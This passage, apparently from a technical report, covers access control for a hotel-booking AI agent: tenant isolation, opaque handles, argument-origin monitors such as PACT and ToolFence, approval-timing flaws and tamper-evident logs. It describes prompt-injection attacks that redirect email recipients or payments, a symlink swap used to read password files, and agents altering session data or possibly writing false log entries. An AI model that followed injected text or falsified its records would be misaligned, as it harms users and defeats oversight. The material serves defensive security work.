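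Comparisons need a different, read-only tool, which could return occupancy and revenue for every hotel the manager oversees but no guest details. The model wouldn't select a hotel because the tool would always cover all of them. Alternatively, the application could run a separate session for each hotel and have ordinary code combine the results. In either case, refunds would stay in sessions pinned to one hotel.

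The manager has to make some extra clicks as a result, and the agent can't follow a guest's history from one hotel to the next on its own. If the agent could propose a switch, the manager would have to confirm it on a screen that takes the hotel's name from the server, not from the model's message. The booking company's support staff benefit most from pinned sessions. An employee who can help any customer has every hotel in E(p), so without pinning, a single malicious note could reach all of them.

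### When the tool mixes up customers

Pinning a session works only if the tool's code applies the pin correctly. Asana, which sells project-management software, released a Model Context Protocol server on May 1, 2025, and on June 4 discovered a bug that could have let users see other organizations' data. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that the exposure was limited to the projects, tasks and other objects covered by each user's permissions.

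Asana took the server offline, fixed the bug, and on June 16 notified every customer with at least one user of the server. SANS, a security training organization, says the server was offline from June 5 to June 17 and that Asana reset all connections, so customers had to reconnect manually.

Asana wrote in a quarterly report to investors that a flaw in one of its AI features had "potentially" made some customers' data accessible to other users of the feature. UpGuard found no indication that attackers had exploited the bug or that anyone had viewed another organization's data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* described the tool as "leaking data for a month", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

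SANS attributes the bug to incomplete enforcement of access control, but the published accounts don't give a technical cause, so it is unclear whether removing a tenant argument would have helped. A rule in the database could have prevented the exposure if the server's code omitted the customer filter, but not if the server reused an answer prepared for another customer.

### Putting the filter in the database

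When each tool applies its own tenant filter, developers have many chances to forget one. With 40 tools and 30 tables, up to 1,200 places could need the filter. A missing filter causes no error, so the tool appears to work while it returns every hotel's records.

Row-level security moves the filter into the database. An administrator attaches a rule to each table, and the server sets the tenant for each connection. The database then returns only that tenant's rows, even if the query doesn't filter by tenant. PostgreSQL and SQL Server have this built in.

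MySQL, the database Fandaqah uses, doesn't have built-in row-level security, so Baig and colleagues built a substitute from views, which are stored queries that programs can read like tables. Each view includes the tenant filter, and the tool's account can read the views but not the underlying tables.

A company that can't change its database can instead require every tool to use a single query builder, a module of application code that adds the filter to every query and rejects raw query text. A developer who tries to bypass the filter within the module gets an error instead of another hotel's data. But the tool's database account can still read every table, so code that opens its own connection bypasses the protection.

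| | Row-level security or restricted views | Single query builder |
|---|---|---|
| Where the filter is | In the database | In application code |
| What a developer has to change | Rules or views for each table | How the tools build their queries |
| What code that bypasses it can read | No other hotel's data | Every hotel's data |

The MySQL views are somewhat weaker than built-in row-level security because they read the permitted tenants from a variable that the application's account can change at any time. SQL Server can make that value read-only for the life of the connection. Fandaqah's production system uses the query builder. The team tested the views on a local copy because installing them in production would require formal approval.

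Database rules are even more important for agents that write their own queries, because such an agent has no tenant argument for a developer to remove. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) explains that systems that turn questions into database queries focus on getting the meaning right and assume that the database's permissions will filter the result. If the agent uses an account that can read every hotel's tables, that filtering doesn't happen.

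### Records linked across hotels

A filter on one table does not protect the tables linked to it. Suppose a guest stayed at tenant 18 last year and now books a room at tenant 17. The software may link the new booking to the contact record that tenant 18 created. If a query for tenant 17's bookings also retrieves the linked contact records, which is called a join, it correctly finds the new booking but also returns tenant 18's record.

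In Fandaqah's database, about two fifths of the links between tables crossed from one tenant to another at least once. For the link with the highest rate, 15.72 percent of rows crossed, and every crossing record the team inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Another link from the same table crossed in only about 0.0014 percent of rows, so a developer couldn't have judged the risk from the table's name. The team calculated these rates without running a leaking query on the production system. The rates describe one company's data, and another system might have far fewer such links or none.

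Fandaqah's query builder handles this by requiring developers to declare each join. It then adds a condition that the linked record belong to the same hotel as the booking. This is safer, but Dana might see the returning guest's booking without any contact details. For her to see them, the two hotels would have to agree to share the record, or tenant 17 would need its own copy.

Some personal data should be left out even when it belongs to the right hotel. In Fandaqah's system, every result passes through a function that masks telephone numbers and email addresses and reduces dates of birth to the year. It leaves guests' names visible, since a clerk who asks about today's arrivals needs them. In a sample of 500 production records, no complete telephone number or email address got through. But the function recognizes personal data by column name, so it could miss a telephone number that a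 clerk typed into a "notes" column.

### Reused connections and slow queries

Opening a database connection takes time, so applications usually keep a pool of open connections and reuse them across requests. This is risky when a connection stores the current tenant. If Dana's request gets a connection last used for tenant 18 and the application hasn't reset it, her query returns tenant 18's records. The query would be correct, and the log might show nothing unusual.

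Fandaqah avoids this by opening a new connection for each request. The team had assumed the delay was negligible, then measured a median of 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a representative query. The connection ran through a virtual private network to a distant server, so a company whose application and database are close together would lose much less time. Baig and colleagues now recommend a connection pool that resets the tenant each time it hands out a connection. They have not built one, because a faulty reset would cause the same leak they want to prevent.

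Queries can also slow down when a user has rights at several hotels. A database finds one hotel's rows quickly with an index, a sorted list that shows where each value occurs. If the session stores the permitted hotels as a list, developers may use a function to test whether each row's hotel is on it. The database then can't look up the right entries directly and has to read the whole index.

Such a query with three hotels in its list took 5,781 milliseconds on one of Fandaqah's tables. The team rewrote it to turn the list into a small temporary table and match the rows against that table. The new query returned the same result in 101 milliseconds. The rewrite helps only where the tenant column has an index, and about a fifth of the tables open to the agent's tools lacked one.

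The query builder writes the hotels directly into each query, so it avoids that problem, but it had another one:

| Hotels the user can access | Query builder, median ms | Restricted views, median ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,378 | 186 |
| 3 | 444 | 383 |
| 10 | 1,065 | 892 |
| 15 | 10,005 | Not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 | 1,549 |

When the number of hotels reached somewhere between 10 and 15, the database switched to a different search method for the builder's queries, which then took about ten seconds. The views, which gave stronger protection, showed no such jump and so were also faster.

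Much of the delay the builder added came from a missing index rather than from tenant isolation itself. For three hotels, the builder added 387 milliseconds to a basic filtered query, and 346 of those came from a condition that hides deleted records. An index covering both the tenant and the deletion date would probably help, but the team couldn't test it because they only had a read-only copy of the database.

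Pinned sessions avoid long lists of hotels. A single hotel was the fastest case with the views, but with the builder it was slower than ten hotels because the database used yet another search method. A company that pins its sessions should therefore measure its own queries rather than assume they will be fast.

The filter can also hide too much. In one heavily used table, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant number, so both methods left them out. No other hotel can see those rows, but an agent could give a manager a revenue total that is far too low, with no sign that anything is missing.

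### Caches and memory

Database rules don't protect copies of data that the application keeps elsewhere. Suppose the booking application saves tenant 17's answer to "Who arrives today?" to respond faster next time. If it files the answer under the question alone, a clerk at tenant 18 who asks the same question could receive tenant 17's guest list. The application should also file each answer under the tenant, and under the user if colleagues have different rights.

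Many agents also search documents through a vector index, which finds relevant texts by comparing embeddings. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in the Model Context Protocol, cites OWASP's warning that an index can leak data if it mixes data with different access restrictions, and Amazon's advice to give each tenant a separate index or filter every search by tenant. Separate indexes are safer if the application selects the index from the user's token, because a search of a shared index can expose other tenants' data if a developer leaves out the filter.

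To save computation, the software that runs the model may also cache its intermediate results for the beginning of one prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Systematization of Knowledge* cites a study of how this sharing can reveal one tenant's prompts to another. The booking company can't fix this in its own database or tools, so it would have to ask the model's provider how the cache separates customers.

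An agent's long-term memory is harder to check because it contains summaries as well as copied records. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group's shared agent that learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and saves them in a common knowledge base. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals the scientist's unpublished research. The colleague does not change an identifier or try to get around any restriction.

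*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study that traces leaks between users to pooled retrieval, where a search of shared memory returns another user's entries. The experiments with Alice's and Bob's airline logins showed a related danger with stored credentials. In both cases, the model receives another person's information before any check on its next tool call.

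The booking company should therefore divide the memory into separate parts and have the application choose which one to search. LangChain's long-term store, for example, organizes entries by namespace, a label that groups related data. The application can build the label from the tenant and user in the verified session, so the model never writes it.

For the regional manager, the label has to include the hotel as well as the manager's name. If the agent saved its notes from tenant 17 under the manager's name alone, it could retrieve them the next day in a session pinned to tenant 18 without querying the database.

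## When the model has to name the record or the recipient

Dana's session can determine the hotel, but which booking to refund and whom to email depend on her request. The model often has to turn that request into a specific booking or email address, and it may choose the wrong one because of text a stranger wrote or through an ordinary mistake.

The strictest way to limit the choice is to have the model pick from a short list prepared by the server. If that is too restrictive, a company can accept other values and check where each one came from. If it has to accept any name, it can look up the object the name refers to and check the object instead.

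### Handles that work only in Dana's session

Suppose Dana writes "Refund Ms. Moreau's booking" and gives no booking number. The agent calls `list_open_bookings`. The server reads Dana's hotel and permissions from her token, finds three open bookings Dana may refund, and gives each one a handle, a short label that stands for the record during this session.

| Handle | What the model receives | What the server stores |
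|---|---|---|
| `amber` | Moreau, December 12 to 14, 180 euros | Tenant 17, booking 4471 |
| `cedar` | Okafor, December 13 to 15, 220 euros | Tenant 17, booking 4478 |
| `linen` | Moreau, January 9 to 10, 95 euros | Tenant 17, booking 4502 |

The model then asks for a refund of 180 euros on `amber`. The server looks up `amber` in the table for Dana's session, finds booking 4471 and confirms that she may still refund it. The table has to be stored where the agent can't edit it, since some agents in the Fandaqah trials altered unprotected session data.

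If the model invents the handle `olive`, the server finds no entry and refuses the call. If a guest's note contains a handle copied from a session at tenant 18, the server still searches only Dana's table, so it finds either nothing or, if both sessions happen to use the same word, one of her own three bookings. Handles should also expire after a few minutes, so that the agent has to fetch a new list.

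*AID-Guard* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions, uses opaque handles in a similar way. The server finds the record behind the handle and ties it to the current session. It checks again before issuing permission and once more when the action takes effect, even if the earlier checks passed.

Dana can also click on the booking before she writes her request. The application can then put the booking number in the task grant, so the model doesn't have to choose a booking.

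### Invented and mistaken identifiers

Handles also reduce ordinary mistakes. Many systems identify records by long random strings, which a model must reproduce exactly. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, from September 2025, reports that replacing these strings with meaningful names, or even with numbers starting from zero, made Claude significantly more precise in retrieval tasks by reducing hallucinations. It gives no figures, and most of its advice comes from work on the company's internal tools.

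Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, measured how often a model invents identifiers. The experiment at Siemens covered 72 tool calls by one model, Qwen3-32B, in six simulated industrial settings. The model invented 43 percent of identifiers when it could write any text, and none when the values had to come from a known list. The second result is largely due to the design, and a model can still choose the wrong entry from a list.

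An earlier case shows why invented identifiers are hard to notice. Someone asked an agent about defects at a factory's bonding station. The agent searched for "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was S4. The database returned no rows, and the agent reported excellent quality, even though the station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week. A booking tool should therefore return an error for an unknown booking number, because an agent could read an empty result as "no refund due".

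*StateMirror* (2026) confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls in 80,036 recorded runs of a coding agent. It looked only at calls that failed or that the surrounding software rejected, so the count would miss a wrong identifier that belonged to a real file. Such errors may do more harm than those that make a call fail. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), one wrong argument in a valid format raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points overall, but by 44.7 points when the call ran without an error.

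Handles don't have to be secret, because guessing one gives the agent nothing that wasn't already on the list. But if the server numbered Dana's three bookings 0, 1 and 2, a slip from one number to another would select the wrong booking. Distinct words are safer, because a garbled word will probably match nothing.

### Checking where each value came from

A list doesn't suit every argument. Dana may want to email someone who isn't in the hotel's records, and nobody can list in advance every text an email might contain.

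In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe PACT, a monitor that checks the origin of each tool argument before the tool runs. They argue that a stranger's text becomes dangerous when it determines where the agent uses its authority, not simply when it enters the context.

Suppose Dana asks the agent to summarize a ferry company's web page about cancelled sailings and email the summary to her manager, whose address she types. The body of the email has to come from the web page, but the recipient must come from Dana. Blocking every call that contains web text would stop her email, but allowing every such call would let text on the page change the recipient.

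PACT gives every argument one of six roles:

| Role | Examples | Usual requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, web address, account | From the user or a more trusted source |
| Command | Shell command, query that changes data | From the user or a trusted constant, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, key | A trusted constant |
| Content | Email body, report | May come from outside |
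| Selector | Record identifier, search filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Setting that allows overwriting | A cautious default |

It also gives every value a list of origins and one of four trust levels:

```
TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL
```

TRUSTED covers constants set by the software, and USER covers what Dana typed. TOOL_OUTPUT is for structured results from internal tools, and EXTERNAL is for web pages, emails and files. When the agent combines two values, PACT keeps all their origins and the lower trust level:

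```
origins(a + b) = origins(a) ∪ origins(b)
trust(a + b)   = min(trust(a), trust(b))
```

If the agent puts Dana's greeting in front of the summary, the combined text is therefore EXTERNAL. Before each call, the monitor checks every argument:

```
trust(value) ≥ the minimum for this argument
origins(value) ∩ forbidden origins = ∅
```

It also checks whether any other conditions attached to the value remain unmet. One failure blocks the whole call.

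| Argument | Minimum | Dana's email | Hijacked email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient (target) | USER | Address that Dana typed: passes | Address from the web page: blocked |
| Body (content) | EXTERNAL | Summary of the page: passes | Summary of the page: passes |

The list of origins matters because an attacker's text may pass through an internal tool. If a formatting tool reformats an address from the web page, the result may be labeled TOOL_OUTPUT, but its list of origins still includes the web page. When Fan and colleagues stopped tracking origins across steps in a controlled test, security fell from 100 to 80 percent.

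Dana might write "my manager" instead of an address. Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence that identifies a permitted recipient from a request to add another one. A trusted staff directory may supply the manager's address, but a document that asks the agent to copy in someone else isn't allowed to expand the permission. PACT can handle the directory with an exception that lets a trusted procedure certify a value for a particular role. The value keeps its origins, and the certificate applies only to that role.

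A refund raises the same problem because the guest's card details come from the booking record, not from Dana. If the card were a target argument that required USER trust, PACT would block the refund unless the company certified that field. It would be simpler to remove the argument and have the refund function read the card from the booking.

### How well PACT worked

Fan and colleagues tested PACT on AgentDojo, using 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attack tasks. They compared it with CaMeL, an earlier defense in which one model plans from the trusted request and a second, isolated model processes untrusted data. On the three models they call the strongest, both defenses reached 100 percent security, but PACT's task completion rate was 8 to 16 percentage points higher.

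| Model | Tasks completed with no defense | With CaMeL | With PACT | Security with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% |

The last column weakens the security result. A score of 96.3 percent means one of the 27 attacks succeeded, so two of the three models resisted nearly all of them without help. For two other models, Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper gives PACT's security as 96.3 percent in the text but 100 percent in the table. The difference in completed tasks is better supported.

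In a smaller test of 17 scenarios, PACT made no mistakes, while CaMeL blocked six legitimate actions. But PACT was given correct labels, and the team used its own simplified version of CaMeL. The team describes CaMeL as judging each call as a whole, whereas Zhou and Zhang describe it as tracking dependencies between individual values. The six errors may therefore partly reflect how the team rebuilt CaMeL.

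Someone or something has to assign the labels. PACT's automatic labeling correctly labeled 87.1 percent of roles and 77.4 percent of origins on 20 real tools. Systematic errors were especially harmful, and security fell to 40 percent when the team labeled every target as content.

The booking company could assign the roles by hand, since it has few tools and their arguments rarely change. In a seven-day trial with 15 tools, setting up the rules took 75 minutes in total. Origins are harder because the system has to work them out during each run, even when the model has reworded a value. PACT looks for exact matches first, then applies fixed rules, and asks a language model about the remaining cases.

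Fan and colleagues think the most important remaining error is trusting a tool's output too much. The booking lookup could easily cause this error because it returns the hotel's payment data and the guest's own note together. The company should label these fields separately, or the note could be trusted as much as the hotel's data.

### Tying each argument to the request

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, start from the user's request instead of general roles. Before the agent acts, a separate model reads only the request and the approved tool descriptions, and states which calls the task needs. It gives each argument one of three bindings, which ordinary code checks before every call:

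| Binding | What the monitor accepts | In Dana's refund |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | A fixed value from the request or a trusted record | The amount, 180 euros |
| Derived | A value that a named tool returned in this session | The card number from the booking lookup |
| Free | Any value | The wording of a message to the guest |

In one ToolFence example, a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, and an attacker's message changes only the account. ToolFence blocks the payment because the account didn't come from the bill. It also blocks the payment if the agent hasn't read the bill yet. ToolFence limits each permission to a set number of uses, so the agent can't repeat an approved payment.

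A derived binding is only as reliable as its source. A forged bill would still pass. If the binding accepted any value from the booking lookup instead of only the card field, an account number in a guest's note might pass too.

On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2 percent to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3 to 64.3 percent. CaMeL also stopped every attack but completed only 43.1 percent of the tasks. In 200 timed cases, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the unprotected agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. Li and colleagues ran all these tests themselves. Their AgentDojo figures aren't directly comparable with PACT's because the models and attacks differ.

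The bindings account for much of the protection. On the ASB benchmark with Llama 3.3 70B, 5.1 percent of attacks succeeded against the full system. Without the binding checks, but with the limits on tools still in place, 24.0 percent succeeded.

If the first list of permitted calls omits a necessary step, another isolated model can approve an addition. Agents under attack on ASB completed 44.3 percent of their tasks with this option and 35.8 percent without it. The lower figure was worse than with no defense. But the reviewing model can make mistakes. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, 29.4 percent of attacks succeeded against Qwen3-max, down from 76.3 percent. Attackers could make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the task by spreading instructions over several records.

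Origin checks also fail when the user passes on the attacker's value. In a separate test, ToolFence wrongly allowed five of 285 unauthorized calls, all from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Similarly, if Dana copied a fraudster's bank details from an email into her request, PACT would label them USER.

### Finding the object behind a name

A value Dana supplies herself can still refer to something other than what she expects. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) examines this problem in coding agents, where many attacks succeed because a check approves a name, such as a file path, and a later step applies that name to a different object.

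For example, a project may contain a file called `config.txt` that is really a link to `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. A rule against reading `.env` has no effect if it only looks at the requested name. Commey's system, ZTAC, keeps the agent in a sandbox and passes its requests through a broker, which handles each one in three main steps:

1. The broker follows any links to find the actual file and notes its inode, the number by which the operating system identifies it.
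2. It compares the actual file with the policy. If a person has to approve the request, the broker displays it as a request to read `.env`.
3. It opens the file without following links and confirms that the inode is the one it authorized. If not, the read fails.

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks, including replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents. A list of permitted tools failed to stop 66 of the attacks, and 56 still succeeded with a command sandbox added. With ZTAC, two succeeded and 14 waited for a person's decision. Both successful attacks disguised a secret and sent it to an address the agent was allowed to contact.

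ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows, partly because it doesn't let programs start other programs. The tests used one small project and no live model, so they measure how well ZTAC contains an agent that an attacker already controls.

The booking company can apply the same principle to "Ms. Moreau's booking". The server should turn the phrase into a permanent record number, check Dana's rights to that record, and pass the number to the refund function. If it passed the guest's name instead, the function would have to search again and might find her January booking.

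### Between the check and the use

Even if the agent picks the right object, that object can change between the check and the action, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, the agent may read that booking 4471 is due a refund of 180 euros, and a clerk may refund it before the agent's call arrives.

Approvals have the same weakness, and Commey found it in an early version of ZTAC. An agent asked to read `cert.txt`, a link to a harmless test certificate, and a reviewer approved. The agent then pointed the link to `.env` and used the approval to read the passwords there. In ZTAC, each approval is now tied to the actual file, works only once, and expires after ten minutes.

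*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews 17 security advisories for three agent products, all about flaws that have since been fixed. In five, an approval remained usable after the facts behind it had changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval didn't cover what the agent did, as when someone approves a change to ticket 42 and the agent changes ticket 99. Checking again just before the action would help in those 12 cases only if the check compared the exact action with the approval.

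As with a shared spending limit, the final check has to happen in the same indivisible step as the change. The booking service could use one database statement to check the booking and reserve the refund:

```sql
UPDATE bookings
SET    refund_status = 'reserved', version = version + 1
WHERE  id = 4471
AND    tenant = 17
AND    version = 7
AND    refund_status = 'none';
```

The `version` number increases whenever someone changes the booking. If a colleague has changed the booking since the agent read version 7, the statement matches no row, and the service doesn't send the money.

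This statement doesn't check whether Dana's approval is still valid. If she withdraws it, the booking stays at version 7, so the update still succeeds. Where a separate service handles approvals, Santos-Grueiro proposes that it issue a short-lived reservation for the exact action. The booking service would use up the reservation in the same step as the update.

A system can also pay a refund wrongly if it checks the approval and the version separately. Suppose Dana approves a refund at version 7 of the booking. A colleague then changes the cancellation terms, which creates version 8. The manager approves a refund under the new terms, then withdraws that approval. Dana's approval is still active, and the manager's refers to the current version, so a system that checked each condition separately would pay, although no active approval covers the current version. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires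 a single approval to meet every condition.

Models rarely make up for a missing authorization check. In tests with five models, the instructions stated the authorization rule, but some approvals or other conditions changed during the task. When the models weren't told of a change, they mostly went ahead with unauthorized actions, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. In tests of LangChain's approval process, a check at the time of each write refused 28 unauthorized changes that the ordinary process had made.

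### Permitted and still wrong

Ms. Moreau has two open bookings. If the model selects `linen` instead of `amber`, the handle is valid, Dana is allowed to refund the booking, and nothing has changed since the server listed it. The hotel then refunds the January stay instead of the December one. The amount would reveal the mistake only if Dana had mentioned 180 euros.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that continued after their code had failed partway through. In a sample of 145 such failures, 30 recoveries caused harm. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, and the rest deleted the user's data or made a new change that was wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. A check for repeated calls would have caught many of the duplicates but none of the new changes that were wrong.

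The booking application can reduce this risk by asking Dana to choose whenever more than one booking fits her request. It should show her the guest, dates and amount from the server's record, because the model's description could contain the same mistake as its selection.

Harmful text in a permitted field is harder to stop. PACT lets the ferry company's page supply the body of Dana's email, so it would also let through a link to a fake payment page. The manager would then receive the link from a trusted colleague. Fan and colleagues exclude such attacks from PACT's guarantee.

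The agent can also put true but private information in a permitted field. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, gave five model configurations misleading notes claiming that a task required certain personal details. The agents included protected details in otherwise valid tool calls in 20.8 to 75.0 percent of sessions, depending on the configuration.

For routine messages such as refund receipts, the booking company can avoid both problems by having ordinary code fill in a fixed template. When the model has to write a summary, the application could remove links and show Dana the text before sending it, but she would still have to notice any false statement or detail the recipient shouldn't have.

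## Records that trace an action to a person

Some wrong refunds will get past every check. When one does, the hotel has to work out who asked for it and why the agent made it, relying on what the booking company recorded at the time.

### One refund in three logs

The booking service might record Dana's refund in any of these ways:

```
service account  10:04:12  caller=invoicing-job               refund 4471  180.00 EUR  paid
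impersonation    10:04:12  caller=dana                        refund 4471  180.00 EUR  paid
delegation       10:04:12  subject=dana  actor=booking-agent  refund 4471  180.00 EUR  paid
```

An investigator could conclude from the service-account line only that something with the invoicing job's credential made the refund. It could have been the job itself, an agent working for any clerk at any hotel, or a thief. The investigator could compare the time of the refund with the application's chat records, but would still have to guess if two clerks had written to the agent in the same minute.

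The impersonation line would be the same whether Dana or the agent made the call, even though it looks more complete. This ambiguity can protect a dishonest clerk. If Dana refunded a friend by hand and blamed the agent, no one could disprove her claim from the log. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) reports that its members have seen AI assistants use impersonation to log in to email and document systems at private equity firms.

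The delegation line shows that the agent made the call using Dana's authority, but not whether she asked for a refund or only asked the agent to look up the booking. Kotz describes comments to NIST in which two industry coalitions call for logs that clearly distinguish human intent from agent execution. To make that distinction, the log entry needs more than the names in the delegation token.

### What an entry should contain

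For Dana's refund, a useful entry would have at least these fields:

| Field | Value for Dana's refund | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Dana's permanent user number and the number of her message | Who asked, and in what words |
| Agent and version | The booking agent, its software release and its model | Whether a recent update changed its behavior |
| Tenant | 17, from the verified token | Whose data the call touched |
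| Task grant | One refund of up to 180 euros on booking 4471 until 10:10 | What the agent was allowed to do |
| Resolved resource | Booking 4471, version 7; the model sent `amber` | Which record the service actually changed |
| Argument origins | Amount from Dana's message, card from the booking record | Whether a stranger's text supplied a value |
| Decision | Allowed, with the version of the rules and any approval | Why the call went ahead |
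| Result | Paid, with the bank's reference number | Whether the money left the account |

Entries for refused calls matter too. If the agent tried three strangers' bank accounts before it used the right card, a log of only successful refunds would not show the attack.

The agent's name alone is a weak identifier because the software behind it changes. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a cryptographic fingerprint of the program as the agent's identifier, so that another party can verify that the registered program is the one running. If the model runs on its provider's servers, a fingerprint of the company's own program doesn't cover the model, so the log should record the model version separately. SpruceID (2026), an identity company, also recommends including the organization that owns the agent, so that others can hold it accountable.

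Existing logs often lack much of this. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed recorded agent runs through a rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. General rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs, because the checker couldn't distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones.

A log of tool calls can also omit the step that caused an error. Suppose Dana tells the agent not to refund anyone without asking her. When the conversation grows long, the agent's software replaces the older messages with a summary that omits her instruction, and the agent then issues a refund without asking. The refund looks normal in the log, and an investigator might conclude that she never set the condition. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept, on average, only 17 percent of the limits users had set.

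They therefore propose an entry each time information moves between the agent's context, its memory and the outside world. Each entry contains fingerprints of the text that went in and the text that came out, so an investigator can follow a value back to its source. They compared this record with two simpler ones in 240 prepared runs, half of which contained a fault:

| Type of record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
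|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All transfers of information | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

When the researchers removed the links between each piece of text and its source, the last figure fell to 48.3 percent. Much of the record's performance therefore depends on those links, which are the argument origins in Dana's log entry. The researchers chose the six families of faults, which the new record was designed to reveal, so it would probably do less well on unfamiliar failures. Entries averaged 524 bytes, and writing one typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

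### Making the log tamper-evident

A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent changes but makes them detectable. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. Each entry's fingerprint includes the previous entry's:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
h3 = H(h2, entry 3)
```

If someone changes 180 euros to 80 in entry 2, the recomputed hashes no longer match h2 and h3. Deleting or reordering entries breaks the chain in the same way.

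Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint after changing an entry, or delete the last few entries without leaving a gap. To prevent this, the company can regularly sign the latest fingerprint and send it to someone who can't alter the log. Agent Flight Recorder, a system that Shah and Kathrotia describe, combines batches of entries into a single fingerprint and can publish it on a public ledger. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries.

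The booking company should send these fingerprints to its customers too. If a fault in its software caused the refund, the company would have a motive to alter the log, and the hotel could detect the change only if it held an earlier fingerprint. Shah and Kathrotia's design doesn't cover an operator who can rewrite the store.

The agent must not write the log, partly because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. A guest's note could also lead it to add a false entry such as "Dana approved this refund". In the replay study, one planted line about a text's origin defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have ordinary code label each text when a tool returns it, and store the log where the agent can't change it.

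Separate storage also helps when an agent fails and its software restores an earlier state. If the record of used approvals were part of that state, restoring it would erase the entry showing that the agent had used Dana's approval, and the agent could use that approval again.

Even an unaltered log can be wrong or incomplete. A hash chain gives false entries the same protection as true ones, and a refund made through an unlogged connection does not appear in the log.

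### How strongly the evidence shows that Dana meant it

An entry can link a refund to Dana on the basis of very different evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Dana signed in at eight | Someone with her login started the session | Whether she asked for anything at ten |
| Her message at ten asks for the refund | Her session sent the request | Whether the agent did what she asked |
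| She approved a screen showing the refund | She had a chance to see the details | Whether the system carried out what the screen showed |
| She signed the exact contents | Her key approved this refund and no other | Whether she controlled the key and read the contents |

The gap between the screen and the action predates AI agents. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, point out that two managers can approve a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file the company later sends to the bank. Their remedy is to put the payment into a fixed format and calculate its fingerprint, which they call a digest:

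```
digest = H(tenant 17, booking 4471, guest's card, 180.00 EUR, one-time number, valid until 10:10)
```

Dana approves this digest, and the payment service recalculates it from the refund it is about to make. If the agent has changed the card or the amount, the digests differ and the service refuses the refund. The one-time number lets the service reject a repeated refund, as with the single-use approvals in Muruaga's system.

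Blackburn and colleagues also stress that a valid signature doesn't prove that the signer still has the authority, so the payment service must also check the signer's current rights, as it would for a stored grant. All the listed authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells this system, but neither point depends on its product.

Non-repudiation is the security term for evidence that a person can't credibly deny. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that approval fatigue undermines it, and this applies to signed approvals too. If Dana signs sixty refunds in two minutes, the signatures prove that she used her key sixty times, but they are weak evidence that she considered each refund. The hotel could therefore require signatures only for large or unusual refunds.

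### Signed mandates for purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signatures to purchases that agents make. The version Google published in September 2025 defines three signed records, called mandates. Suppose Ms. Moreau asks her own agent to book another room at Dana's hotel.

If the customer is present for the purchase, the hotel signs an offer with the room, dates and price. Her device shows her the offer, and she signs it with a key stored on the device. Her signature creates a cart mandate, which prevents the hotel from changing the price later and makes it hard for her to deny having accepted it.

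If she wants the agent to book while she is asleep, she first signs an intent mandate. It might allow one room in December for up to 200 euros and expire after three days. It also includes the agent's plain-language restatement of her request. The agent can then accept an offer that fits the mandate.

A payment mandate gives the card network and the bank information about the purchase, including whether an agent took part and whether the customer was present. The bank could then apply stricter checks if the customer was absent.

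In a dispute, a cart mandate lets the hotel show that Ms. Moreau signed for this room at this price, while an intent mandate lets it show only that the booking was within her limits. If the agent chose a non-refundable room because of misleading text on a website, her signature on the intent mandate would still be valid, although she never chose that room. The restatement has a similar weakness, because a model wrote it and she may have signed it without noticing a mistake.

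AP2 covers purchases, but the booking company could apply its distinction between cart and intent mandates to refunds. A signature on one refund would resemble a cart mandate, and Dana's standing instruction for the Monday deposits would resemble an intent mandate.

### Binding a face to an agent

A signature shows that someone used Dana's key, but a colleague could have used it at an unlocked computer. In *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026) instead propose BIND, a system that ties a fresh image of the user's face to one agent and one task.

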